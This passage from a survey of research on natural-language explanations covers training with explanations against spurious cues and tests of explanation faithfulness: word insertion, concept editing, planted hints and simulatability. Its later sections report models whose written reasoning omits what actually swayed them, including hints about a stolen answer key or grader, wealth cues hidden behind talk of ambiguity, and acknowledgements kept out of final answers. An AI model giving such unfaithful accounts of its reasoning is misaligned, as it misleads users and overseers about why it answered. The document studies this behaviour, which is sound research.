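| e-SNLI | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| SBIC | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

Ludan and colleagues mainly report how far accuracy falls when they plant a cue. Explanations reduced the average fall by 1.2 points on ComVE, 9.1 on CREAK, 15.4 on e-SNLI and 6.5 on SBIC. They also measured the correlation between the model's answers and the cue, which is 1 if the model gives one answer exactly when the cue is present and 0 if the two are unrelated. On e-SNLI, explanations reduced the correlation from 0.49 to 0.18.

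The fall in accuracy can mislead, because a model that starts near chance can't fall much further. On CREAK, T5-base with explanations scored 41.4 per cent without a cue and 41.6 with one. It counts as robust by this measure, but guessing would have been more accurate. Absolute accuracy is a safer measure, and for davinci it improved clearly on CREAK and e-SNLI, slightly on SBIC and not at all on ComVE.

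Some of the results also look noisy. For the label-only model on e-SNLI, Ludan and colleagues report 76.0 per cent in one table and 85.8 in another with the tense cue, and 70.6 and 61.4 with the cluster cue. The average gains on CREAK and e-SNLI are probably too large to be noise, but differences of a few points for a single cue mean little.

Training with explanations did not stop a model from relying on one of the simplest cues, a username in the post. Ludan and colleagues introduce their method with an example in which a GPT-3 model labels a harmless post offensive because it mentions a username, and training with explanations corrects the mistake. But in the full test of that cue, accuracy was 42.6 per cent with labels only and 38.3 per cent with explanations, and the correlation between the answers and the "@" sign fell only from 0.99 to 0.92. Explanations did help with a cue based on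 words for women in e-SNLI, where they raised accuracy from 55.8 to 86.6 per cent.

Ludan and colleagues also ran a shuffling test, but they swapped explanations only between examples with the same label. On CREAK and e-SNLI, with three of the cues, real explanations improved accuracy by 10.25 points on average and swapped ones by 2.85. Ludan and colleagues suggest that even an irrelevant explanation may distract the model from the cue. Alternatively, the swapped explanations may still have taught the model something, since people word their explanations differently for each label.

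Whether a human wrote the explanations mattered less. GPT-3 wrote explanations for the training data after seeing the correct labels and ten human-written examples. Training on GPT-3's explanations raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations.

### Why the two studies disagree

The strength of the cue probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Ludan and colleagues varied it on e-SNLI by adding training examples that broke the link between the cluster cue and the label. A correlation of 1.0 in the table means they added no such examples. The other columns show GPT-3 davinci's accuracy after training on labels only, and how many percentage points that accuracy changed with explanations.

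| Correlation of cue and label | Labels only, 1,000 examples | Change with explanations | Labels only, 4,000 examples | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.4 | −4.6 | 94.4 | −4.6 |
| 0.6 | 85.8 | −3.0 | 90.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 84.2 | +2.8 | 88.4 | +1.4 |
| 0.9 | 81.0 | +5.8 | 83.2 | +7.8 |
| 1.0 | 61.4 | +18.4 | 58.8 | +28.8 |

In Ludan and colleagues' experiments, explanations helped only when the correlation between cue and label was about 0.8 or higher. If both labels are equally common and half the examples contain the cue, a correlation of 0.8 means that the cue predicts the right label 90 per cent of the time. Few natural cues are that reliable. Even a classifier that can use every cue in SNLI's hypotheses is right only 67 per cent of the time. The large z-statistics that Ross and colleagues found for words like "for" partly reflect SNLI's size, since even a modest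 association is highly significant in half a million pairs. For cues of this strength, Ludan and colleagues' results suggest that explanations would help little or do slight harm.

Cue strength may also explain why more data had opposite effects. When a cue is perfect, every new training example fits it. With the length and tense cues on ComVE and SBIC, training on labels alone was slightly better on average with 1,000 examples, but training with explanations was 8.4 points better with 4,000. The amount of data was not the only change, because Ludan and colleagues saved money by training on the larger sets for one pass instead of four, at a higher learning rate. In natural data, a larger sample also contains more exceptions, such as sleeping families who really are asleep, and a model can learn from these without explanations.

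This explains why the benefit shrinks but not why explanations do harm. The harm may come from the model also having to learn to write explanations. Even without a planted cue, explanations lowered davinci's accuracy on three of the four datasets and lowered the accuracy of Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, by an average of 13.2 points.

Model size probably matters as well, because larger models lose less accuracy from the extra task. Averaged over the four datasets and main cues, explanations raised absolute accuracy by 1.8 points for Ada (2.7 billion parameters), 5.1 for Babbage (6.7 billion), 8.4 for Curie (13 billion) and 6.3 for davinci. The trend is upward but not steady. Even Ada has more than three times as many parameters as the largest model in Ross and colleagues' study. Ludan and colleagues also tested the base versions of T5 and BART, which both studies include, and explanations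 nearly always lowered those models' absolute accuracy.

The effect of the order of the answer and the explanation is harder to judge. Ross and colleagues' models give the explanation after the answer, too late to influence it directly, while Ludan and colleagues' models give the explanation first. One would expect explaining first to do more to keep a model from relying on a cue, but neither team varied the order while keeping everything else the same.

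Results for BART-base suggest that writing the explanation before the answer may reduce a small model's accuracy. With 1,000 ordinary e-SNLI examples, explanations lowered its accuracy from 85.6 to 46.2 per cent in Ludan and colleagues' two-label version of the task, but raised it from 75.4 to 75.6 per cent in Ross and colleagues' three-label version. However, Ludan and colleagues trained for four passes over the data, while Ross and colleagues trained for up to 50 and also included every example without its explanation. Ludan and colleagues' model could have done badly only because it had not yet learned to write explanations.

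The planted cues may also be easier to avoid because explanations seldom mention them. An annotator has no reason to discuss the length of a sentence or the tense of its first verb. But any good explanation of the sleeping pair includes "sleeping", so learning to write the explanation does not teach the model to rely on other features. The result for words about women is evidence against this idea, since explanations in e-SNLI often mention the person in the photo, yet they protected the model well from that shortcut.

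In Hase and Bansal's artificial task, explanations did not help when the cue and the reason for the label always agreed in training. Explanations could guide GPT-3 without examples that separated the two, however, perhaps because it had already been trained on English text before fine-tuning.

### Explanations in prompts

In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave five language models prompts with eight solved examples. They tested the models on eight adversarial datasets, which are built to make models fail. Seven, including HANS and ANLI, test inference, and the eighth tests whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing.

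The explanations came from people or from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), which was given the correct label. In one version, ChatGPT was first given one human explanation for each label. The table gives the average accuracy He and colleagues reported for each model.

| Model | No explanations | Human | ChatGPT, no human examples | ChatGPT, with human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 53.5 | 46.4 | 57.1 |
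| Zephyr 7B | 59.8 | 59.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 48.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 69.7 |

Human explanations improved the average for only two of the five models, while ChatGPT's improved it for all five when ChatGPT was given human examples to follow. This may be partly because ChatGPT's explanations were better, since three of the four people who rated 200 explanations preferred them. Without human examples, ChatGPT's explanations helped only GPT-3.5 Turbo.

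These results are weaker evidence about shortcuts than the fine-tuning experiments. Eight examples are hardly enough to teach a model to associate "sleeping" with contradiction. A model might answer an adversarial test question wrongly because of a shortcut it learned in earlier training, or because the question is hard.

### Tests on newer models

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, repeated this design with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Phi-4 and an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Explanations written by GPT-4o raised average accuracy across eight adversarial test sets by between two and three points for four of the models and made no difference for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The benefit was smaller than before, and on HANS, the test most closely tied to shortcuts, it no longer appeared for every model. GPT-4o scored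 88.1 per cent on HANS without explanations and 86.4 with them, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 73.1 to 78.3.

Much of the remaining benefit of explanations seems to come from reasoning before answering. On the three rounds of ANLI, GPT-4o averaged 64.4 per cent with ordinary examples, 68.2 with explained ones, and 68.8 with ordinary examples and an instruction to think step by step. Honda and Oka conclude that a strong model learns little from one explanation per example that it could not work out itself.

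They got better results by having the model argue for every label before choosing one. For the sleeping pair, the model would also have to argue for entailment, which a premise about playing in the tide doesn't support. This raised GPT-4o's average on ANLI to 70.9 per cent. For all five models, it also did better than single explanations on average across the eight adversarial sets. Ross and colleagues had found that explaining the wrong options hurt BART-large, but their model explained them only after answering.

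Arguing for every label can lower accuracy on ordinary data. Phi-4's accuracy on SNLI was 85.5 per cent with ordinary examples, 90.0 with single explanations and 80.5 with arguments for all three labels. Honda and Oka suggest that SNLI's single labels may hide real ambiguity. Accuracy may also fall because a cue is useful on data that contains it, so a model that stops following the cue loses some correct answers.

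Honda and Oka changed only the prompts, so their results do not show whether fine-tuning a newer model on explanations would protect it from cues. Recent work on reasoning models gives some reason for caution. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) argues that small models trained on a larger model's reasoning learn spurious links between questions and answers when the reasoning does not support the answer. Its remedy is to give more weight to training examples whose reasoning supports the answer well. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proposes giving less weight to examples that mainly change how the model produces the final answer rather than the steps before it.

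*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) applies the idea of a misleading cue to these models. A model receives a question with a hint and writes plausible steps to the correct answer. If the model gets the question wrong without the hint, the paper classifies those steps as shortcut reasoning.

### Methods that need no explanations

Other methods reduce a model's reliance on cues without using explanations. Some give more weight to training examples that break the usual pattern, and others add counterfactual examples. Neither Ross and colleagues nor Ludan and colleagues compared explanations with these methods, so their results do not show whether collecting explanations is the best use of an annotator's time.

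In a related test, Ludan and colleagues took GPT-3 models already trained on e-SNLI with planted cues, using labels but no explanations, and put ten examples in the prompt in which the cue did not predict the label. Average accuracy rose from 71.4 to 79.8 per cent, but only to 74.4 when each example had an explanation. Training on 1,000 explanations had given 84.4, so the ten examples without explanations provided more than half of that benefit. Choosing such examples requires knowing about the cue or having some data without it, whereas training on explanations requires neither.

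Honda and Oka compared prompts containing explanations with a method that searches up to 44,000 labelled examples for ones similar to the new question. With both GPT-4o and Phi-4, the prompts with explanations scored about one point higher on average across the adversarial sets, and they needed only eight labelled examples and one written explanation per label.

Other methods change the training procedure. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) trains a model on all the data, then again on a minority of examples that go against the common patterns. The method in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* scored 71.9 per cent on HANS, compared with 54.3 for ordinary training in the same experiment. These results come from different models and training data, so they are not comparable with Ross and colleagues' scores.

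In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) planted cues that perfectly predicted the label, much as Ludan and colleagues did. In their product reviews, every training review containing "movie" was negative and every one containing "book" was positive. Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in the model's internal representation included "film" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing", so the model was treating "movie" as a criticism. Chew and colleagues limited this by penalising changes to the original language model, or by freezing it and training only the final classifier. They report that accuracy on data without the cue came close to accuracy on data with it.

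Counterfactual examples may be the most natural alternative to explanations, because they also need human effort. *Mind the instructions* (2023) describes exposing a model to counterexamples as an effective remedy for spurious correlations. An annotator who can explain why the sleeping pair is a contradiction could instead edit the text so that the family is in bed, then relabel the pair. A model that relies on "sleeping" would mislabel the edited pair, which would raise its label loss, whereas the explanation leaves that loss unchanged.

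## Testing explanations by editing the input

Editing the input to put the sleeping family in bed can test a model's explanation as well as its answer. If the model still answers "contradiction", its answer did not depend on the tide, even if its explanation cited the tide.

In tests of this kind, the researcher changes one feature of the input, sees whether the prediction changes, and checks whether the explanation mentions the feature. An explanation can fail by omitting a feature that changed the prediction or by citing one that had no effect. The researcher needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so the tests also work on models whose internals are secret.

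### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into inputs and checked whether the model's explanations mentioned the insertions that changed its predictions. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony around him, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted "neutral" and explained, "Not all men are tall." When the hypothesis became "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention "blue", the word that had changed the prediction.

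Let ŷ be the model's prediction for the original input. Inserting a run of words W gives an edited input, for which the model predicts ŷ′ and writes the explanation ê′. The explanation fails the test if

$$\hat{y}' \neq \hat{y} \quad\text{and}\quad W \cap \hat{e}' = \varnothing$$

An explanation fails the test if the prediction has changed and none of the inserted words appears in the new explanation. Ideally a paraphrase would also count as a mention, but the program looks only for the words themselves. One of the researchers read 800 test cases to see whether this mattered and found no paraphrases.

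The words come from either an editor or a random baseline. The editor is a T5 model trained to fill in one to three hidden words of an input, given the label that the tested model predicts. At test time it receives a different label and generates words that would suit that label, with four candidates at each of four random positions. The random baseline puts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, again with four candidates at four positions.

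Atanasova and colleagues tested four designs of self-rationalising model, all built on the smaller T5 that Wiegreffe and colleagues had used. They differ in whether one model or two produce the label and the explanation, and in whether the explanation is written for a particular label. For each dataset, the table shows the percentage of failures for the design that failed most.

| Dataset and source of words | Prediction changed | Words missing from the explanation, where it changed | Failures among all test cases |
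|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, random | 35.21 | 57.82 | 20.36 |
| e-SNLI, editor | 60.00 | 45.66 | 27.39 |
| e-SNLI, either | 67.31 | 55.03 | 37.04 |
| CoS-E, random | 52.34 | 79.47 | 41.60 |
| CoS-E, editor | 53.83 | 86.17 | 46.38 |
| CoS-E, either | 67.45 | 87.54 | 59.04 |

The highest combined rate on ComVE, the task of spotting which of two sentences defies common sense, was 51.90 per cent.

### What the failure rate means

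The test covers only explanations of edited inputs, and checks only whether they mention the inserted words. An explanation that omits "blue" might still correctly report something else that influenced the model. The e-SNLI result therefore does not mean that 37 per cent of the model's explanations are unfaithful and the other 63 per cent are faithful, and Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

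The rate also depends on how many edits the researcher tries, because a test case counts as a failure if any one edit exposes an omission. If each edit independently had a 5 per cent chance of exposing an omission, 16 edits would expose at least one in 56 per cent of cases. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that trying more positions and words could raise their figures.

A low failure rate can be just as misleading, because a model whose prediction never changed would have no failures, however poor its explanations were. The rate also depends on which words are inserted. In ten of the twelve comparisons across designs and datasets, explanations omitted random words more often than the editor's words. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that this is because the random words are rarer in the datasets. If "semi-formal" seldom appears in the human explanations a model was trained on, the model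 may be unlikely to write it, whatever effect the word had on its answer.

The higher rate on CoS-E probably also reflects gaps in its human explanations, since a model that imitates them will leave out inserted words too. When Atanasova and colleagues changed "Where can books be read?" to "Where outside can books be read?", one model switched its answer from "table" to "backpack" and explained that "books are usually stored in backpacks", which is not much worse than many of the human explanations.

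### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

The second test by Atanasova and colleagues checks whether the stated reason is enough to produce the prediction. They turn the explanation into a new input, and the explanation fails if the model then makes a different prediction.

The e-SNLI test relies on a short list of templates that fits 97.4 per cent of the training explanations. One template is "X is the same as Y", and the test takes X as the new premise and Y as the new hypothesis. In one example, the premise described people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis was that they were having a chat before going in to work. The model predicted "neutral", with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The test then paired "People are talking" with "They are having a chat", and the model predicted entailment. The new explanation was that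 one is a rephrasing of the other, which contradicts the first explanation.

For ComVE, the explanation replaces the sensible sentence of the pair. One model correctly picked "Monkeys have long necks" as the sentence that defies common sense, and gave the explanation "Monkeys have short necks." When it had to choose between those two sentences, it picked the one about short necks as defying common sense.

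On e-SNLI, the test found failures in 7.7 to 9.7 per cent of all test cases, depending on the design. These rates are low partly because Atanasova and colleagues could rebuild an input for only 39 to 45 per cent of the cases, since both parts had to be sentences with a subject and a verb. For the design with the highest rate, about 24 per cent of the rebuilt inputs produced a different prediction. On ComVE, where they could rebuild every input, the rate ranged from 22.7 to 40.3 per cent. They found no way to rebuild CoS-E questions with rules.

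A failure here can also be interpreted in more than one way. A rebuilt pair is shorter and plainer than the captions the model trained on, and it lacks details that the original explanation assumed, so the model may change its answer because the new input is unusual.

The best design differed between the two tests. A single model that writes the label and then the explanation had the lowest combined rate of omissions on all three datasets, but it had the most failures when Atanasova and colleagues rebuilt the ComVE inputs. Camburu and colleagues had hoped that a pipeline that writes the explanation first would be more trustworthy, but it was not consistently better on either test.

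### Weighing mentions against the size of the shift

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model can pass the insertion test every time by copying its whole input into the explanation. The explanation then includes every inserted word but doesn't show which words mattered. They add that the test doesn't measure the size of a change in probability. An edit that moves a label's probability from 49 to 51 per cent may count as a change of prediction, while one that moves it from 1 to 49 per cent does not.

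They replaced the pass-or-fail rule with a correlation. The size of a shift is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before the edit, P, and after it, Q:

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

The shift in predicted probabilities is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to labels that had none. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is that four horses pull a carriage and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Llama 2 70B gave "neutral" a probability of 75.0 per cent and "contradiction" 23.6 per cent. Adding "joyous" before "horses" changed these to 4.9 and 94.4 per cent, a shift of about 0.70. The new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The reasoning is poor, but the explanation includes the word that changed the prediction.

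Let I<sub>i</sub> be the size of the shift for edit i, and let M<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it does not. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (I_i - \bar{I})(M_i - \bar{M})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i - \bar{I})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i - \bar{M})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages. A score near 1 means that explanations mention the words that caused large shifts and omit the others, and a score of 0 means that mentions carry no information about the size of the shift.

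Suppose four edits cause shifts of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and only the first two change the predicted label. The average shift is 0.3125, and the shifts differ from it by 0.2875, 0.1875, −0.2125 and −0.2625. The square root of the sum of the squared differences is about 0.48. If the explanations mention only the first two edits, each M<sub>i</sub> is 0.5 above or below its average. The numerator is then 0.5 × (0.2875 + 0.1875 + 0.2125 + 0.2625) = 0.475, the second square root is 1, and the correlation is about 0.99. The table compares other patterns of mentions.

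| Edits the explanations mention | Omissions among the two changed predictions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 of 2 | 0.99 |
| First and third | 1 of 2 | 0.16 |
| First, second and third | 0 of 2 | 0.63 |
| All four | 0 of 2 | undefined |

The simpler test gives a perfect score to three of these patterns, including the one in which the explanations mention everything. The correlation falls when the explanations also mention the third edit, which hardly mattered. If they mention all four, M<sub>i</sub> never varies and the correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero), so a model can't raise its score by copying the input into its explanations.

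Siegel and colleagues applied both measures to Llama 2 models prompted with 20 examples that included human explanations. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the inputs, then used another model to discard the four fifths of the insertions that made the least sense. The table shows results for the largest model when it gave its label before its explanation. The omission rate here is a share of the changed predictions, so it is not comparable with the 37 and 59 per cent above.

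| Dataset | Omission rate, per cent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3 | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1 | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0 | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations look the most faithful by the omission rate, but by the correlation they are the least faithful and close to uninformative. The model's explanations imitate ECQA's long human explanations and repeat much of the question, including the inserted word. The correlation was highest for the largest model on e-SNLI and ComVE. Writing the explanation before the label lowered the correlation from 0.411 to 0.304 on e-SNLI and raised it from 0.172 to 0.238 on ComVE.

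The correlation still treats any appearance of the inserted word in the explanation as a mention. In another pair, Siegel and colleagues inserted "gloriously" into a hypothesis about children playing, and the model explained that children cannot be "gloriously playing" and napping at once. The adverb appears only because the model copied the phrase, so counting it as a stated reason gives the explanation too much credit. A model that copies phrases containing influential words will therefore score too high.

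### Editing concepts

Random adverbs are easy to insert, but people usually worry more about a model relying on someone's sex or income. A text may express these in several places, so Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) edited whole concepts in *Walk the Talk?*.

In one test, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time. Its explanations mentioned traits or skills in 85 per cent of trials, age in 62 per cent and gender in none. The genders were then swapped and everything else was left unchanged. If gender had not affected its choices, GPT-3.5 should still have preferred the 26-year-old, who was now a man. Instead, it preferred the 54-year-old woman 70 per cent of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

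To do this for a whole dataset, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version. The causal effect of a concept C on question x is the average divergence between the answers to the edited and original questions:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

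Here c is the concept's original value, ℂ′ is the set of alternative values, and x<sub>c→c′</sub> is the question after the edit. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the share of explanations for the original and edited questions that present the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. A question may have only three or four concepts, and 50 answers give a noisy estimate, so a statistical model pools data from related concepts and questions.

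Matton and colleagues tried this on 30 questions about social bias from a task Turpin and colleagues designed in 2023. Each question is ambiguous but includes a detail that a model could cite to justify a biased choice. One asks who is generally incompetent, a rich man checking the oven temperature or a low-income man asking for help with measurements.

| Concept | GPT-3.5, CE | GPT-3.5, EE | GPT-4o, CE | GPT-4o, EE |
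|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the men's wealth, which had a large effect on its answers, but always mentioned what the men were doing, which had almost none. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When wealth was removed from the question, it often picked the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. The effect of wealth was therefore not simple prejudice. Matton and colleagues think that safety training makes the model decline to choose when it sees a social group, and that its explanation hides this.

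GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question, even though its explanations also omitted the influence of wealth, because they were right about the other two concepts. Over all 30 questions it scored 0.75, against 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. But the 90 per cent intervals overlap widely (GPT-3.5's runs from 0.42 to 1.00), so the ranking is uncertain. The specific omissions are more informative than the average scores.

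The explanations were less faithful on 30 questions from medical licensing exams, with scores of 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a question about a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, removing her mental state on arrival changed Claude's answers more than removing any other concept (a CE of 0.32), yet none of Claude's explanations mentioned her mental state. All of them cited her vital signs, which had a CE of 0.07.

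The method depends on GPT-4o making clean edits, and Matton and colleagues found some errors in them. It can also give misleading results when concepts overlap. If two details in a case both imply the same diagnosis, removing just one may not change the model's answer, so the model will appear to use neither.

### Planting hints

A researcher can also plant a feature that points to a particular answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) added such features to prompts for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before it answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two such features: a positional pattern in the answers to the solved examples, and an answer attributed to an authority. Turpin and colleagues found that the features shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

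The usual version of the test starts with a multiple-choice question that the model has answered without help. The researcher adds a hint that points to a different option and asks again. The test counts only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option. The explanation passes if it acknowledges the hint, and another language model usually judges whether it does. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three models with three to eight billion parameters, and at least 80 per cent of the explanations failed for every model, dataset and type of hint.

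Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Young, they used six kinds of hint and found that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions, giving 5,976 runs for each type of hint. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows how many answers switched to the hinted option, and how often the written reasoning acknowledged the hint, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

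| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| A Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| Tags in front of the question contain this answer as the "answer key" | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The model chose this answer in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
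| The hinted option always comes first | 186 | – |

The hint about the stolen answer key changed more than half of the answers, and the hint about a previous conversation changed about 11 per cent. MiniMax-M2.5 changed its answer least often (20.2 per cent of runs) and Qwen3.5-27B most often (44.6 per cent). The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size.

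Young asked each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may be due to chance, in which case the hint had no influence to acknowledge. The last row of the table gives a rough limit on chance switches, since it would include them too and has only 186 switches. Chance therefore cannot explain much of the first four rows, but it might explain a fair part of the 650 cases in the fifth, and so some of that row's low acknowledgment rate.

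DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of influential hints in Young's test, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. Such rates depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and rewording the hints can change them a great deal.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on the kind of answer the hint suggests. In a study by Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. Most hint tests include only hints to wrong answers, so they would not detect such a difference.

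### Reasoning and final answers

Most of the acknowledgements in Young's study appeared in the reasoning that models wrote before answering, which users often do not see. In a cruder count based on keywords such as "professor", about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of the final answers contained acknowledgements. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the evidence does not establish this, because a final answer is a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning.

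Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, addressed this by adding a user's suggested answer to factual questions and telling each model to end with a line naming what its answer relied on, or "none". To account better for chance, they counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present and at most once in four attempts without it. If the model gave that answer in at least three of four attempts without the suggestion, they counted the suggestion as non-influential, and the model should not name it.

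Nine of the eleven frontier models in this study credited only 1 to 31 per cent of the suggestions that influenced them. GPT-5 mini credited 71 per cent and GPT-5.5 credited 55 per cent, but they also credited 65 and 23 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions a model credits and the share of non-influential ones it does not. GPT-5 mini scored (0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53, barely better than the 0.50 a model would get by always or never crediting the suggestion. No model scored higher than GPT-5.5, which got 0.66.

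Current models did poorly on an easy request, since the suggestion is in plain view and the instruction asks about it. The results also show why a test should include features that had no influence. If the test had counted only omissions, GPT-5 mini would have ranked as the most faithful of the eleven models.

A test that checks only the chosen answer still misses smaller influences. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told three small reasoning models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought an option was correct. They asked each question hundreds of times to estimate how these hints changed the answer probabilities. A hint raised the log-odds of the hinted option, log(p/(1 − p)), by about the same amount on average for any starting probability p between 0.1 and 0.9. The dog's opinion had almost the same effect as the friend's, and the professor's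 had a larger effect. Two of the models became more likely to choose the hinted option even when told that the source of the hint was never right.

For example, a log-odds shift of 1.5 would raise a probability of 0.5 to about 0.82, and one of 0.1 to about 0.33. In the second case the hint more than triples the chance of the option, but the model will usually still answer something else. A hint test would leave out most of those runs, so their explanations would not be checked for a mention of the dog. Guo and colleagues did not measure how often the models mentioned the influence, though they quote Qwen 3.5 2B's reasoning, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

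### Edits that act indirectly

All these tests rely on the assumption that an explanation should mention any edit that changes the prediction. Atanasova and colleagues themselves object that an inserted word might shift the model's focus to another part of the input, and the model might then base its decision on that part. In the suit example, adding "blue" could have made the model give more weight to "tall". "A man is not a tall person" would then be a fairly accurate explanation of the answer, and the test would wrongly fail it.

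They reply that the explanation should still mention the edit, because the edit changed the prediction. This follows the literature on counterfactual explanations, which treats such an edit as the explanation of the change. They also expect indirect effects to be rare, particularly when the researcher only inserts words, but they leave this for others to investigate.

The first part of the reply is right for someone who wants to know why the answer changed. That person needs to hear about "blue", however it influenced the answer. But a model's explanation usually explains why it gave this label to this input, and the intermediate step may be the better reason for that. The second part of the reply is a guess. A random adverb that is irrelevant to the label, such as "ardently" in a sentence about paying taxes, seems quite likely to change a prediction by disturbing how the model reads the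 other words.

There is some evidence that planted hints can affect answers indirectly. A model may read that a professor favours option B, write an argument for B, and then choose B because of the argument. Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it takes, and found that hints can influence the answer through written reasoning that never mentions them. In such a case the argument did help produce the answer, and the explanation omits only why the model argued for B. That omission may matter more than anything in the argument to a user deciding how far to trust the answer.

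## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model

Tests that edit the input check whether an explanation mentions one feature the researcher chose. A more general test measures how much the explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. Researchers call this property simulatability and the observer, who may be a person or another model, the simulator. The principle is that someone who knows what a model's answer depends on should be able to predict its answers to related inputs.

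### With and without the explanation

The test has two phases. In the first, the simulator sees an input and the model's answer to it, then predicts the model's answer to a related input. In the second, it also sees the model's explanation of its original answer and predicts again. The simulatability gain is the simulator's accuracy in the second phase minus its accuracy in the first. The simulator has to predict the model's answer even when it expects that answer to be wrong.

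Suppose a model answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping", and otherwise compares the two sentences correctly. It has called the sleeping-family pair a contradiction. The made-up table below shows what a simulator might predict for five other pairs (C is contradiction, E entailment and N neutral). Without an explanation, the simulator assumes the model answers correctly. The human-style explanation is that the family cannot be playing in the tide and sleeping at the same time, and the other is that the hypothesis contains "sleeping".

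| Premise | Hypothesis | Model's answer | No explanation | Human-style reason | Cue named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family plays in the tide | The family is having dinner | C | C | C | N |
| Family plays in the tide | The family is in the water | E | E | E | E |
| Family is asleep in bed | The family is sleeping | C | E | E | C |
| Family is asleep in bed | Some people are sleeping | C | E | E | C |
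| Family plays in the tide | Nobody is sleeping | C | E | E | C |
| Correct predictions | | | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

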